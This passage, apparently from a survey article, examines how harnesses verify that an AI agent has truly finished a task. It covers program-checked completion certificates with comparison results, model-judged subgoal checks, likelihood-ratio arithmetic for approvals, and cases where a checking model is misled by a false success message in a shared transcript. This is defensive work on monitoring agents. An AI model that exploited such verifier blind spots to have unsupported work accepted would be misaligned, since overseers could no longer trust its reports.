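For a question about a customer's total spending, the certificate might list "total" as the slot, 120 dollars as the value, the records of three order lookups as the evidence, and "sum" as the transform. An ordinary program then checks that the certificate fills every required slot, that each lookup succeeded and covered the right customer and dates, and that the three amounts add up to 120. If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and the run continues.

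Liu compared this method with a controller built around an existing completion check and with a language model that read the agent's whole record. Half of the 132 runs for each method began with all the evidence in place, and half with some of it missing.

| Method | Stopped without support (of 66) | Continued needlessly (of 66) | Completed with support (of 132) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
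| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Certificate | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The certificate prevented every false stop without causing needless work on complete runs, whereas the language model approved 18 unsupported answers and refused 21 good ones. But requiring certificates saved no calls, and it took 0.9 more turns per run and about 4,650 more tokens than the controller. It also left 35 of the 132 runs without a supported answer, because blocking a false stop doesn't provide the missing evidence.

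The tasks were synthetic, all the methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most of the faults were ones the program checked for. On three kinds of fault that weren't in the original design, the certificate still allowed no false stops in 18 runs, while the controller allowed six. The guarantee also depends on a correct list of requirements. If the list omits "exclude cancelled orders", the program can approve a wrong total that is fully documented. A certificate shows only that the recorded evidence supports the answer, so it can't detect a false record.

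### Checking the result itself

Agents that change things can check the outcome of their actions. In the web agent that Aghzal and colleagues built, a model checks the outcome of each subgoal. When a subgoal keeps failing, the agent continues from the last one it completed, or writes a new plan if it judges the old one unusable. One round of replanning substantially improved subgoal completion and task success.

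But the researchers also used a model to judge which subgoals were complete when they scored the runs, so an error that let the agent move on too early could also raise its score. They did check a sample of the judgments by hand.

A simple calculation shows how much an approval is worth:

odds of completion after approval = odds before × (share of finished subgoals accepted / share of unfinished subgoals accepted).

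Suppose a subgoal has a 50% chance of being finished. With the error rates from *LADDER*, approval by GPT-6 Astra raises that probability to 84% (a likelihood ratio of 71.1/13.6), and approval by Gemini 3.7 Flash raises it to 95% (59.4/3.4). A direct query that finds the new address in the customer database leaves almost no doubt, because the query would almost never return that result if the database still had the old address.

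A second model may help even less than its error rates suggest if it reads the same transcript as the agent. When a tool returns a success message for an update that failed, that message can mislead both. The database query provides evidence from outside that transcript. Models are also poor at spotting redundant steps in other agents' transcripts, which is another reason not to rely on a second model alone.

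Even a perfect check of whether a subgoal is complete can't make up for an agent's lack of skill. In *LADDER*, a robot system that used the simulator's true state for this check succeeded on 29.6% of tasks, compared with 25.0% for a system that checked camera images. The first system also received the correct list of subgoals, so even this small difference may not come entirely from the better check.

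Many tasks have no such check. An agent can't query a database to find out whether a research report is thorough enough. A support agent may have no access to the customer's phone. A payment that takes effect 90 seconds late will be missing from the first query's results. Tests can check that code does what the tests' author specified, but not that the author specified everything the user wanted.

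In these cases, the harness has to use the best available evidence, and which evidence is best can change within a single task. PSP-Agent's prompt tells it to trust the camera over its tool's report when an object should be on an open plate, because the object may have rolled off after the tool released it. For a deep bin, the prompt tells it to trust the tool's report instead, because the camera can't see inside and reaching in again might take the object back out.
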